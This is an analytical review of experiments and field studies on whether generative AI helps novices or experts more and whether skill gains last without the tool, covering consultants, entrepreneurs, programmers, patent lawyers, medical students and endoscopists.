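Part of the answer comes from an experiment that tested the same tool on tasks it could and could not do well. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in 2023. Each consultant did one task without AI and then a similar one under one of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with brief training in writing prompts.

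About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market, in 18 steps that ranged from brainstorming to writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do these steps well from simple prompts. On a scale from 1 to 10, the work averaged 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 and 5.9 with GPT-4 and training. Consultants with AI also worked about 25% faster.

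The researchers measured each person's skill by how well they had planned a new drink without AI, then split the AI users at the median skill score. Both halves did better on the shoe task than on the drink task, and the weaker half improved more. But the researchers used the drink score both to sort people and as the baseline, so regression to the mean would exaggerate the weaker half's gain.

Scores were more spread out with AI, which is another reason to doubt that it mainly pulled weaker consultants up towards stronger ones. Their standard deviation was 0.45 without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4 and 0.52 with GPT-4 and training. AI may have reduced differences in skill while creating other differences, such as in how much of its text people used. The experiment is strong evidence that AI improved the work, but it shows less clearly whose work improved most.

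The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential to grow. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes with crucial details. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion unless the user guided it.

| Group | Correct | Average minutes | Coherence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 | 5.9 |
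| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 26 | 7.3 |

Consultants with AI finished sooner and wrote more coherent recommendations, but were more often wrong. Graders scored coherence without knowing the right answer, and AI raised the score even for wrong recommendations. Anyone who judged the justifications by coherence alone would have preferred the less accurate group. Training in prompting did not reduce errors and may have increased them. Of the consultants using AI, 60% of those with training were correct, compared with 71% of those without it, although this difference could be chance (p = 0.08).

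An writes that less skilled consultants were more likely to fall into this trap, but the main text of the published article does not report that comparison. It reports that consultants with a year or less at BCG were about 12 percentage points less likely to be right, and that those who had solved the earlier case were about 11 points more likely. These figures combine consultants with and without AI, so they don't show whether AI misled weaker consultants more.

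The experiment also included only one case of this kind, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 failed at it. A current model might solve it. The experiment shows that a tool can make skilled people worse at a task in their own field, but it doesn't show that experts gain more than novices on hard tasks.

### Small businesses in Kenya

The best evidence that stronger users can gain more comes from *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), a randomized experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. Half of them were given an assistant built on GPT-4, which they could use through WhatsApp. The others received business training guides, which they hardly used. The businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food restaurants, and the typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year.

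The researchers measured skill by business results, combining each business's revenue and profits from three surveys before the experiment. They called businesses above the median high performers and those below it low performers. They compared each half with similar businesses that did not have the assistant, so regression to the mean can't explain the difference.

On average, the assistant had no clear effect on revenue and profits. But according to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, it lowered low performers' results by nearly 10% and may have raised high performers' results by over 15%. The two effects differed by more than 0.20 standard deviations. In an appendix, Otis and colleagues show that the loss is better established (p = 0.02 after correcting for the number of tests) than the gain (p = 0.09).

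High and low performers asked similar questions, received similar advice and were about equally likely to act on it, but they differed in which suggestions they chose. The assistant offered three to five ideas per question, and the average owner received nearly two dozen. Low performers more often chose generic ideas, such as cutting prices or advertising. High performers found changes that suited their business, such as alternative power during blackouts or a new car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

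A sensible-sounding idea, such as cutting prices, can do harm. In an invented example, a café sells 100 meals a day for 200 shillings each. Each meal costs 150 shillings to make, so the café earns 5,000 shillings a day. If the owner cuts prices by 10%, she earns 30 shillings per meal instead of 50 and has to sell 167 meals a day to earn as much as before. An owner who knows her costs and her customers can see that she is unlikely to sell that many, but the assistant doesn't have this information unless she provides it.

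This supports An's claim about judging output, but not the claim about framing the problem, since the two groups asked similar questions. However, the analysis of what people chose was exploratory, and profit is an imperfect measure of skill. A more profitable business may have a better location or more savings, and its owner can afford to buy a generator when the assistant suggests one. The high performers were also mostly young owners of young businesses, so they were experts only compared with the other participants.

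### Programmers who used AI more and gained less

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found a similar pattern among programmers. They trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million contributions made to open-source projects written in Python from 2019 through 2024. They measured experience by how long a programmer had been active on GitHub, a code-sharing website.

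In a study of GitHub developers, newcomers used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced developers. The researchers also compared the output of each of about 100,000 US developers at different times. Moving from no AI to 29% AI-written code, the US average at the end of 2024, was associated with 3.6% more contributions per quarter. Senior developers accounted for all of this increase. Their contributions rose by 6.2%, or about three more for someone who normally makes 50, while early-career developers showed no significant change.

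Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and find its mistakes, but they did not observe how people checked the code. Developers also chose when to use AI, so some may have used it most in quarters when they were already busy with a new project. The researchers counted contributions without judging their quality, and by that count a beginner who finished the same amount of work in half the time would show no gain.

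In contrast, less experienced developers benefited more in a trial that An cites, where developers with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, completed a task 55.8% faster. The results may differ because trial participants have a defined task to finish, while contributors to an open-source project also have to decide what the project needs and fit new code into what is already there. Neither study tested this explanation.

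### Sales agents in the middle

A study from before ChatGPT suggests that dividing people into novices and experts can hide the group that gains most. *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2021) used randomized field experiments to compare sales training by an AI coach with training by human managers. Middle-ranked agents gained the most from having the AI coach instead of a human one, while those at the top and bottom gained less.

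One possible explanation is that the weakest agents received more feedback than they could absorb, while the strongest were reluctant to take advice from a machine. Luo and colleagues recommended tailoring the AI coach to particular groups of agents and using it alongside human coaches. Combining the two raised productivity further.

The coach trained people for later work rather than helping them with a decision at hand, so the result may not carry over to decision-support tools. It still matters for studies that split people at the median, as the consultant and Kenyan experiments did. If people in the middle gain most, the split puts half of them in the "low" group and half in the "high" group, and the two groups may show similar gains.

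### Do novices reach expert level?

Novices can gain more than experts from an AI tool and still perform worse, so a remaining gap is not evidence that AI amplifies differences in skill. For example, if a tool raises a novice's score from 40 to 70 and an expert's from 80 to 85, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 15, but the novice with the tool still scores lower than the expert without it.

This roughly describes what happened when BCG consultants tried data science in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues. The consultants, most of whom had no coding experience, spent 90 minutes on each of two tasks drawn from coding, statistics and prediction. Some had ChatGPT with GPT-4 and brief training in using it, while a control group learned to use the websites data scientists normally consult. Data scientists did the same tasks without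 AI to provide a benchmark.

Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction. As a group, they still scored lower than the data scientists. Those who already had some coding skill matched the data scientists on coding and statistics but not on prediction. A little relevant knowledge may therefore be enough for people using ChatGPT to match experts on some tasks.

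The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could not solve them alone, which makes the size of these gains impressive. However, the trial enrolled 986 consultants, its abstract gives a sample of 573, and only 487 submitted work for scoring. The results would be biased if struggling participants gave up more often in one group than in the other. The trial also can't show whether the data scientists would have gained more or less than the consultants, because the data scientists had no AI.

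After using ChatGPT, the consultants were worse than the control group at predicting which problems it could solve. Success with a tool on one task may therefore make people trust it too much on the next.

*Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) describes an experiment that gave AI to experts at IG Group, a British financial technology company. The 78 employees in the study had to develop an idea for an article on the company's website and then write it. Some were experienced writers of such articles, some were marketing specialists who worked alongside those writers, and some were technologists (developers and data scientists) with no background in marketing or writing. The researchers randomly gave some people AI, and the company's executives rated the results from 1 to 5.

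| Task | Group | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing the idea | Writers | 3.82 | 4.12 | 0.30 |
| | Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 1.14 |
| | Technologists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 1.03 |
| Writing the article | Writers | not given | 3.96 | unknown |
| | Marketing specialists | not given | 3.92 | unknown |
| | Technologists | 3.42 | 3.38 | −0.04 |

With AI, all three groups developed about equally good ideas. The non-experts gained more even relative to how much they could improve. They closed more than half of the gap to a perfect score, while the writers closed about a quarter.

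The technologists gained nothing from AI when writing the article, although marketing specialists with AI again did about as well as writers with AI. The researchers learned from interviews that people needed only to recognise a good topic to develop an idea, while writing required them to decide which of the AI's words to keep. Many technologists pasted its text into their articles, whereas the marketing specialists knew enough about good content to improve it.

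The researchers call this limit the "AI wall". The experiment had an average of only 13 people for each group with or without AI, so minor differences in the table mean little. We also can't tell whether the writers gained more than the technologists on the article or started higher, because we don't have the writers' unaided scores. But the technologists' two results are informative because the same people gained a full point on one task and nothing on the next.

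### Conditions that separate the two patterns

Experts may gain more than novices when the tool's output is hard to check and poor without guidance, and when the tool needs a lot of steering. Novices may gain more under the opposite conditions.

The table compares these conditions with the results, including those of the customer-support study, in which newer agents gained most.

| Study and task | Can novices check the output? | Good without guidance? | Steering needed | Who gained more? |
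|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Partly | Yes | Little | Novices |
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues: new shoe | Partly | Yes | Little | Probably the weaker half |
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues: brand case | With difficulty | No | Much | Not reported (users lost on average) |
| Otis and colleagues: business advice | With difficulty | Mixed | Some | High performers |
| Daniotti and colleagues: open-source code | Partly | Mixed | Much | Senior developers |
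| Luo and colleagues: sales coaching | Unclear | Unclear | Little | The middle group |
| Wiles and colleagues: data science | Partly | No | Much | Unknown (experts had no AI) |
| IG Group: developing an idea | Yes | Yes | Little | Non-experts |
| IG Group: writing an article | Not the technologists | Partly | Some | Unknown (technologists gained nothing) |

The conditions fit most of the studies that compared gains, but this is a rough check rather than a test, because once we know that experts did better at a task, it is easy to decide that the task needs "much" steering. The conditions also tend to occur together, so we can't tell from these studies which matters most.

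The data-science trial fits least well. ChatGPT could not do the tasks without people guiding it at several steps, yet consultants with little or no coding experience gained a great deal. One reason may be that when a program crashes, a beginner knows something is wrong and can show ChatGPT the error message. After a bad price cut, the owner gets no such warning and may blame a slow month. But beginners in the GitHub study could run their code too, which makes that result harder to explain. Working code can still be wrong for a project in ways that only an experienced developer would notice, but the study did not measure this.

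The sales-coaching study doesn't fit either, because the middle group gained most, and a condition that simply favours novices or experts wouldn't explain that. Perhaps people need some knowledge to use a tool's advice, but those who know a great deal have less to learn from it. The data-science trial fits the first half of this idea, since consultants with some coding skill came closest to the experts. But that trial compared final scores, not gains, and those consultants probably started ahead.

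How much the tool's suggestions vary in quality may matter more than whether the task is complex. Otis and colleagues make a similar point. To illustrate, suppose an assistant gives two shop owners the same ten suggestions, and each owner acts on two of them.

- If every suggestion would raise profit by 4%, both owners gain about 8%, however they choose.
- If two suggestions would raise profit by 10%, five would do nothing and three would lower it by 5%, the best choice gains about 20% and the worst loses about 10%. An owner who chooses at random gains about 1% on average.

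The average suggestion is worse in the second case, but an owner with good judgment gains more than twice as much as in the first. This could explain why the assistant had no clear average effect in Kenya while helping some businesses and harming others. It also suggests that researchers could predict who will gain from a tool before anyone uses it by asking experts to rate a sample of its suggestions. Knowledge should matter most where the ratings vary widely and novices can't reproduce them.

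Most of these studies used GPT-4 or other tools from 2024 or earlier. Better tools probably make fewer bad suggestions, which should help novices most. One prediction is that experts will keep their advantage by moving on to harder tasks, but nobody has tested it. Some of the knowledge that helped in Kenya was local, such as what customers wanted. Even a much better model would lack it unless the owner knew that it mattered and mentioned it, or the model asked.

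## Do the gains remain when the tool is taken away?

Some gains remain, but better work with a tool doesn't show that someone has become more skilled without it. In a three-month trial, patent lawyers wrote better drafts with AI, but afterwards only the senior lawyers did better than their colleagues on a task without it. Novices can also learn from a tool. Medical students diagnosed lung cancer more accurately on their own after seeing an AI's predictions. But developers who used a chatbot for an unfamiliar programming task understood less afterwards than those who worked alone.

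### Performance with the tool and skill without it

Suppose two trainees can each solve 50% of a set of problems. The first practises with an AI tool and the second practises without it. After three months, the first solves 80% with the tool and 55% without it, and the second solves 60%, also without it. The first trainee does better work as long as she has the tool. She has also learned something, but less than the second trainee.

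To find out whether a tool builds skill, researchers have to compare people who practised with it to people who practised without it, and test both groups unaided. If they find no gain, the tool added nothing to ordinary practice, but its users may still have learned from practising.

Whether people learn from practising with a tool might depend on what they already know. A patent's claims define what it protects, so if a claim says that the hinge of a folding chair must be steel, a competitor can avoid the patent by using aluminium. A tool that writes "a hinge" spares a junior lawyer this mistake, but he may never learn why the wording matters. A senior lawyer can compare the tool's wording with what she would have written and work out which is better, so she practises judging claims even when she writes fewer of them.

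Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, argues that AI disrupts the ways lawyers build expertise, such as drafting, research and learning how sure to be when the answer is uncertain. But a tool can also show novices good examples they would otherwise rarely see, and novices have more to learn from them than experts do. The argument about prior knowledge therefore needs testing.

### Three months of patent drafting

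Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* They randomly gave 90 of 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms an AI writing tool for three months of ordinary work, while the other 43 kept using their existing legal software. The tool could rewrite passages, insert text, give feedback and look for inconsistencies. They counted lawyers with at least seven years of experience as senior.

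Park (2026), in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, reports that the lawyers drafted parts of a patent from notes and drawings of a fictional invention after about ten days, and again after about 90. At the end they also had to correct a patent draft full of errors and list its strengths and weaknesses, and nobody could use AI for this review.

Two attorneys from a separate firm scored each piece of work without knowing who had used AI. They rated whether the patent would hold up in court, whether it was accurate, complete and clear, and whether its claims were broad and flexible enough.

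| Task | Who could use AI | Lawyers who finished (without tool / with tool) | Difference for lawyers given the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, day 10 | Those given the tool | 35 / 70 | +0.34 SD |
| Draft, day 90 | Those given the tool | 31 / 67 | +0.38 SD |
| Review, day 90 | Nobody | 29 / 62 | Seniors +0.45 SD, juniors no average gain |

The gain of 0.34 SD equals a rise of about ten percentile points among the lawyers without the tool. The gain was almost the same at day 90, so three months of practice did not noticeably increase it, although the later task was harder.

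Juniors' drafts improved more than seniors', but the trial was too small to establish that difference. Only about 100 people finished each draft, so the two groups' gains would have to differ by roughly 0.8 to 1 SD to be clearly distinguishable from chance in a simple comparison.

The order reversed in the review without AI. Seniors who had used the tool did better than seniors who hadn't. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a summary by two of the researchers, reports that juniors who had used it were no better on average than other juniors, but had more high scores and more low ones. Perhaps some juniors used the tool to learn and others used it to avoid the work, but confirming this would require measuring how they used it.

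David Autor, an MIT economist, calls AI a "performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". He said that only lawyers who already had a mental model of the work improved their underlying skill (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*).

That explanation is plausible, but the review task may also have favoured seniors. Reviewing other people's drafts is close to what senior lawyers normally do, so three months of checking a tool's suggestions may have been good practice for it. Juniors may have become better at drafting, which the trial did not test without AI. The researchers had also used AI to generate the flawed draft, so lawyers who had used an AI tool for three months may have been more familiar with the mistakes in such text, and seniors may have been quicker to learn to recognise them.

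### Seven juniors without the tool

The bigger problem is the number of juniors. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 91 of the 133 lawyers finished the whole trial. Nearly a third of each group dropped out (28 of the 90 with the tool and 14 of the 43 without it), so there is no sign that the tool drove people away. But the kinds of people who left may still have differed between the groups. For example, if struggling juniors were more likely to stay when they had the tool, the juniors with the tool would look less skilled at the end.

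Only 24 of the lawyers who did the review were juniors, and only seven of those had worked without the tool. A rough calculation from these numbers gives a margin of error of about ±0.9 SD for juniors and ±0.5 SD for seniors, though adjusting for differences between firms could narrow both. The tool's true effect on juniors' skill could therefore be a gain as large as the 0.45 SD estimated for seniors, or a loss of the same size.

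The estimated effects on seniors and juniors differ by about 0.45 SD, with a margin of error of about 1 SD, so the trial is only weak evidence that who learns depends on experience. The wider spread of juniors' scores is also uncertain because it is estimated from only seven people. The true spread could plausibly be anywhere from two-thirds to more than twice the spread among those seven.

The researchers had hoped for a larger trial. Their preregistered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), allowed for up to 350 lawyers. It also had the lawyers review sample drafts in both rounds, but they did so only in the second, so we can't measure how much each lawyer improved at reviewing. Random assignment makes up for this on average, but less reliably in a group as small as the juniors.

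Google made the tool, paid the study's direct costs and employed six of the seven authors, and all 11 firms did patent work for it. According to the registered plan, the group with the tool was twice as large as the other partly because of Google's goals for acquiring users. Blind scoring by an outside firm gives some protection against bias. A company selling AI would also have no obvious reason to want the result for juniors.

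Three months is also a short part of a legal career, so a junior who learned nothing extra from the tool in that time might still learn from it later, once he knows more, or might fall behind colleagues with years of unaided practice.

### Medical students learning to read lung scans

Novices gained lasting skill in two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital (He, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*). In this study, 336 medical students with no experience of reading scans attended a one-hour lecture on lung disease, then a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. They then judged whether the growths on 30 chest scans were cancerous, which half of them were.

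The researchers randomly assigned each student to see an AI model's output in the workshop, the test, both or neither. The model outlined the growth, listed features such as its size and location, and gave a probability of cancer. It was right on 25 of the 30 test scans.

| AI in the workshop | AI in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% |
| No | Yes | 75% |
| Yes | No | 71% |
| Yes | Yes | 81% |

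Only the results of students who took the test without AI show what the workshop taught. Among them, those who had trained with AI were right 71% of the time and the others 68%, a gain of about three points (interval 0 to 6). The AI-trained students raised fewer false alarms, but the share of cancers they caught was about five points lower, although this could be chance. Training with AI could therefore make students slightly more accurate overall but still harm patients, if it also leads them to miss more cancers.

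Training with the model also taught students how to use it. When the model was right, students who had trained with it rejected its answer 16% of the time, compared with 23% for those who first saw it in the test. When the model was wrong, both groups rejected its answer about two-thirds of the time. Training therefore reduced under-reliance without increasing over-reliance. This accounts for the six-point difference between these groups.

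The second experiment found a larger lasting gain. Another 240 students took a similar test, but none of them had AI for the last 15 scans. Students who never had AI were right on 78% of these scans. Those who had seen the full AI output for the first 15 scans were right on 88%, and the share of cancers they caught was also about ten percentage points higher.

A third group saw only the AI's outline and probability in the workshop, then took the whole test without AI. They were right on 82% of the last 15 scans. The students could therefore learn something from a tool's answers even without explanations.

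The gain also held when the researchers simulated panels of three students deciding by majority vote. On the last 15 scans, panels of students who had used AI earlier in the test were 93% accurate, compared with 82% for panels of students who had never had it. This suggests that the students who had used AI had not all learned to make the same mistakes, which would have made a second opinion less useful.

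However, the ten-point gain may have little to do with AI itself. Students who saw the model's output on the first 15 scans were in effect practising with a mostly correct answer key, while the others practised without feedback. Showing students the true diagnoses might have taught them as much or more. The workshop comparison is fairer because an instructor gave both groups similar information about each case, and it showed a smaller effect.

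The students also took the test soon after training, so we don't know how long the gain lasted. The experiments didn't include radiologists either, who might have learned more from the model's output because they know what to look for, or less because they had less to learn.

### Developers learning a new library

A chatbot had the opposite effect on programmers. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic experiment, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. A randomly chosen half could use a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

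Developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a significant difference (p = 0.01) that the paper reports as 17%. They did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how the library worked.

More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years but were novices with this library. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of programming experience, so general experience did not prevent the loss. The study can't show whether experience reduced the loss, because only four participants had under four years of it.

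People differed widely in how they used the chatbot, which the average does not show. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the users into six groups.

| How people used the chatbot | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
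| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who used the chatbot to understand the library scored far higher than those who left the thinking to it. Having it write code did not rule out learning, since the highest-scoring group, made up of two people, did this and then asked about the result. Making many requests was not a sign of learning either, since the people who kept asking the chatbot to fix their code took the longest and scored the lowest.

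These groups are very small, and people chose how to use the tool. Those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or better programmers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that access to a chatbot reduced learning on average, but it only suggests that asking for explanations prevents this. The experiment in which students learned more with ChatGPT when told to focus on understanding is consistent with that possibility.

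The researchers may also have encouraged shortcuts by paying participants a flat fee and telling them to finish as fast as they could. An employee who expects to use the library for years has more reason to learn it. But coding agents do far more without the user's involvement than a 2024 chatbot does, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to reduce learning even more.

The pilots for this experiment also show how hard it is to measure skill without AI. In two of them, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check compliance. Studies that can't check this may underestimate the difference between people with and without AI.

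Both the developers and the medical students were novices at the task, so prior knowledge doesn't explain why their results differ. The difference more likely comes from what the tools left them to do. A student who saw a 70% probability of cancer still had to look at the scan and make a decision, and He and colleagues suggest that this effort produced the learning. A developer could paste in working code without reading it. The consultants who used ChatGPT for data science also lost their new abilities when the tool was taken away.

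### Law students who used AI from the start

However, giving a chatbot a large part of the task doesn't always harm later work. In the 2026 Minnesota trial, upper-level law students used Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarize a legal rule and then applied the law without AI. The researchers had worried that using AI for the first step would make students understand the material less well and do worse later, but the trial didn't find this harm.

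The students who had used AI did better even after they lost access to it. The result surprised the researchers, according to *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association interview with one of them, Daniel Schwarcz. Midwest Frontier AI adds that students who had AI throughout outperformed those who had it only for the final revision.

One explanation is that AI gave students a clearer account of the rule, which made it easier to apply. Working out a rule from several legal sources takes a lot of effort, and someone who gets the rule wrong will also apply it wrongly. If AI helped in this way, the students may have gained a better starting point for this problem rather than a skill they could use on the next one. To test for a lasting skill, researchers would have to give them new sources and ask them to find the rule without AI.

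Upper-level students also had some legal training, which may have helped them follow and check the AI's summary. First-year students might have learned less from the same text. The study did not compare students with practising lawyers, and its authors warn that harmful effects may appear only after longer use.

### Experienced doctors after three months with AI

Experts have less to learn from a tool than novices, but they can lose skills they already have. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss among 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The doctors examined patients' bowels with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but the doctors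 still did some examinations without it.

In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The drop of six percentage points was statistically significant (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained so after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If AI caused a drop of this size, doctors working without it would miss adenomas in about 60 more people per 1,000.

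Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist, called the study the first real-world clinical evidence that AI can erode doctors' skills, in a commentary published with it. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention and so searched less carefully when it was off.

But the study was observational. It compared the same centres before and after they introduced AI, with no control group, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed to workload. The doctors did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. They may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier or more tired.

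In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, which is also lower than the rate before AI was introduced. Since such tools usually increase detection, the patients or working conditions may have changed, or the doctors may have lost more skill than the AI made up for. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The study had no novices, so it doesn't show whether experience makes a loss of skill more or less likely. It also measured doctors' performance soon after they started using AI, not whether they recovered after a few weeks without it. A stronger test would randomly assign experienced doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then compare both groups without it, as Autor and colleagues did with lawyers.
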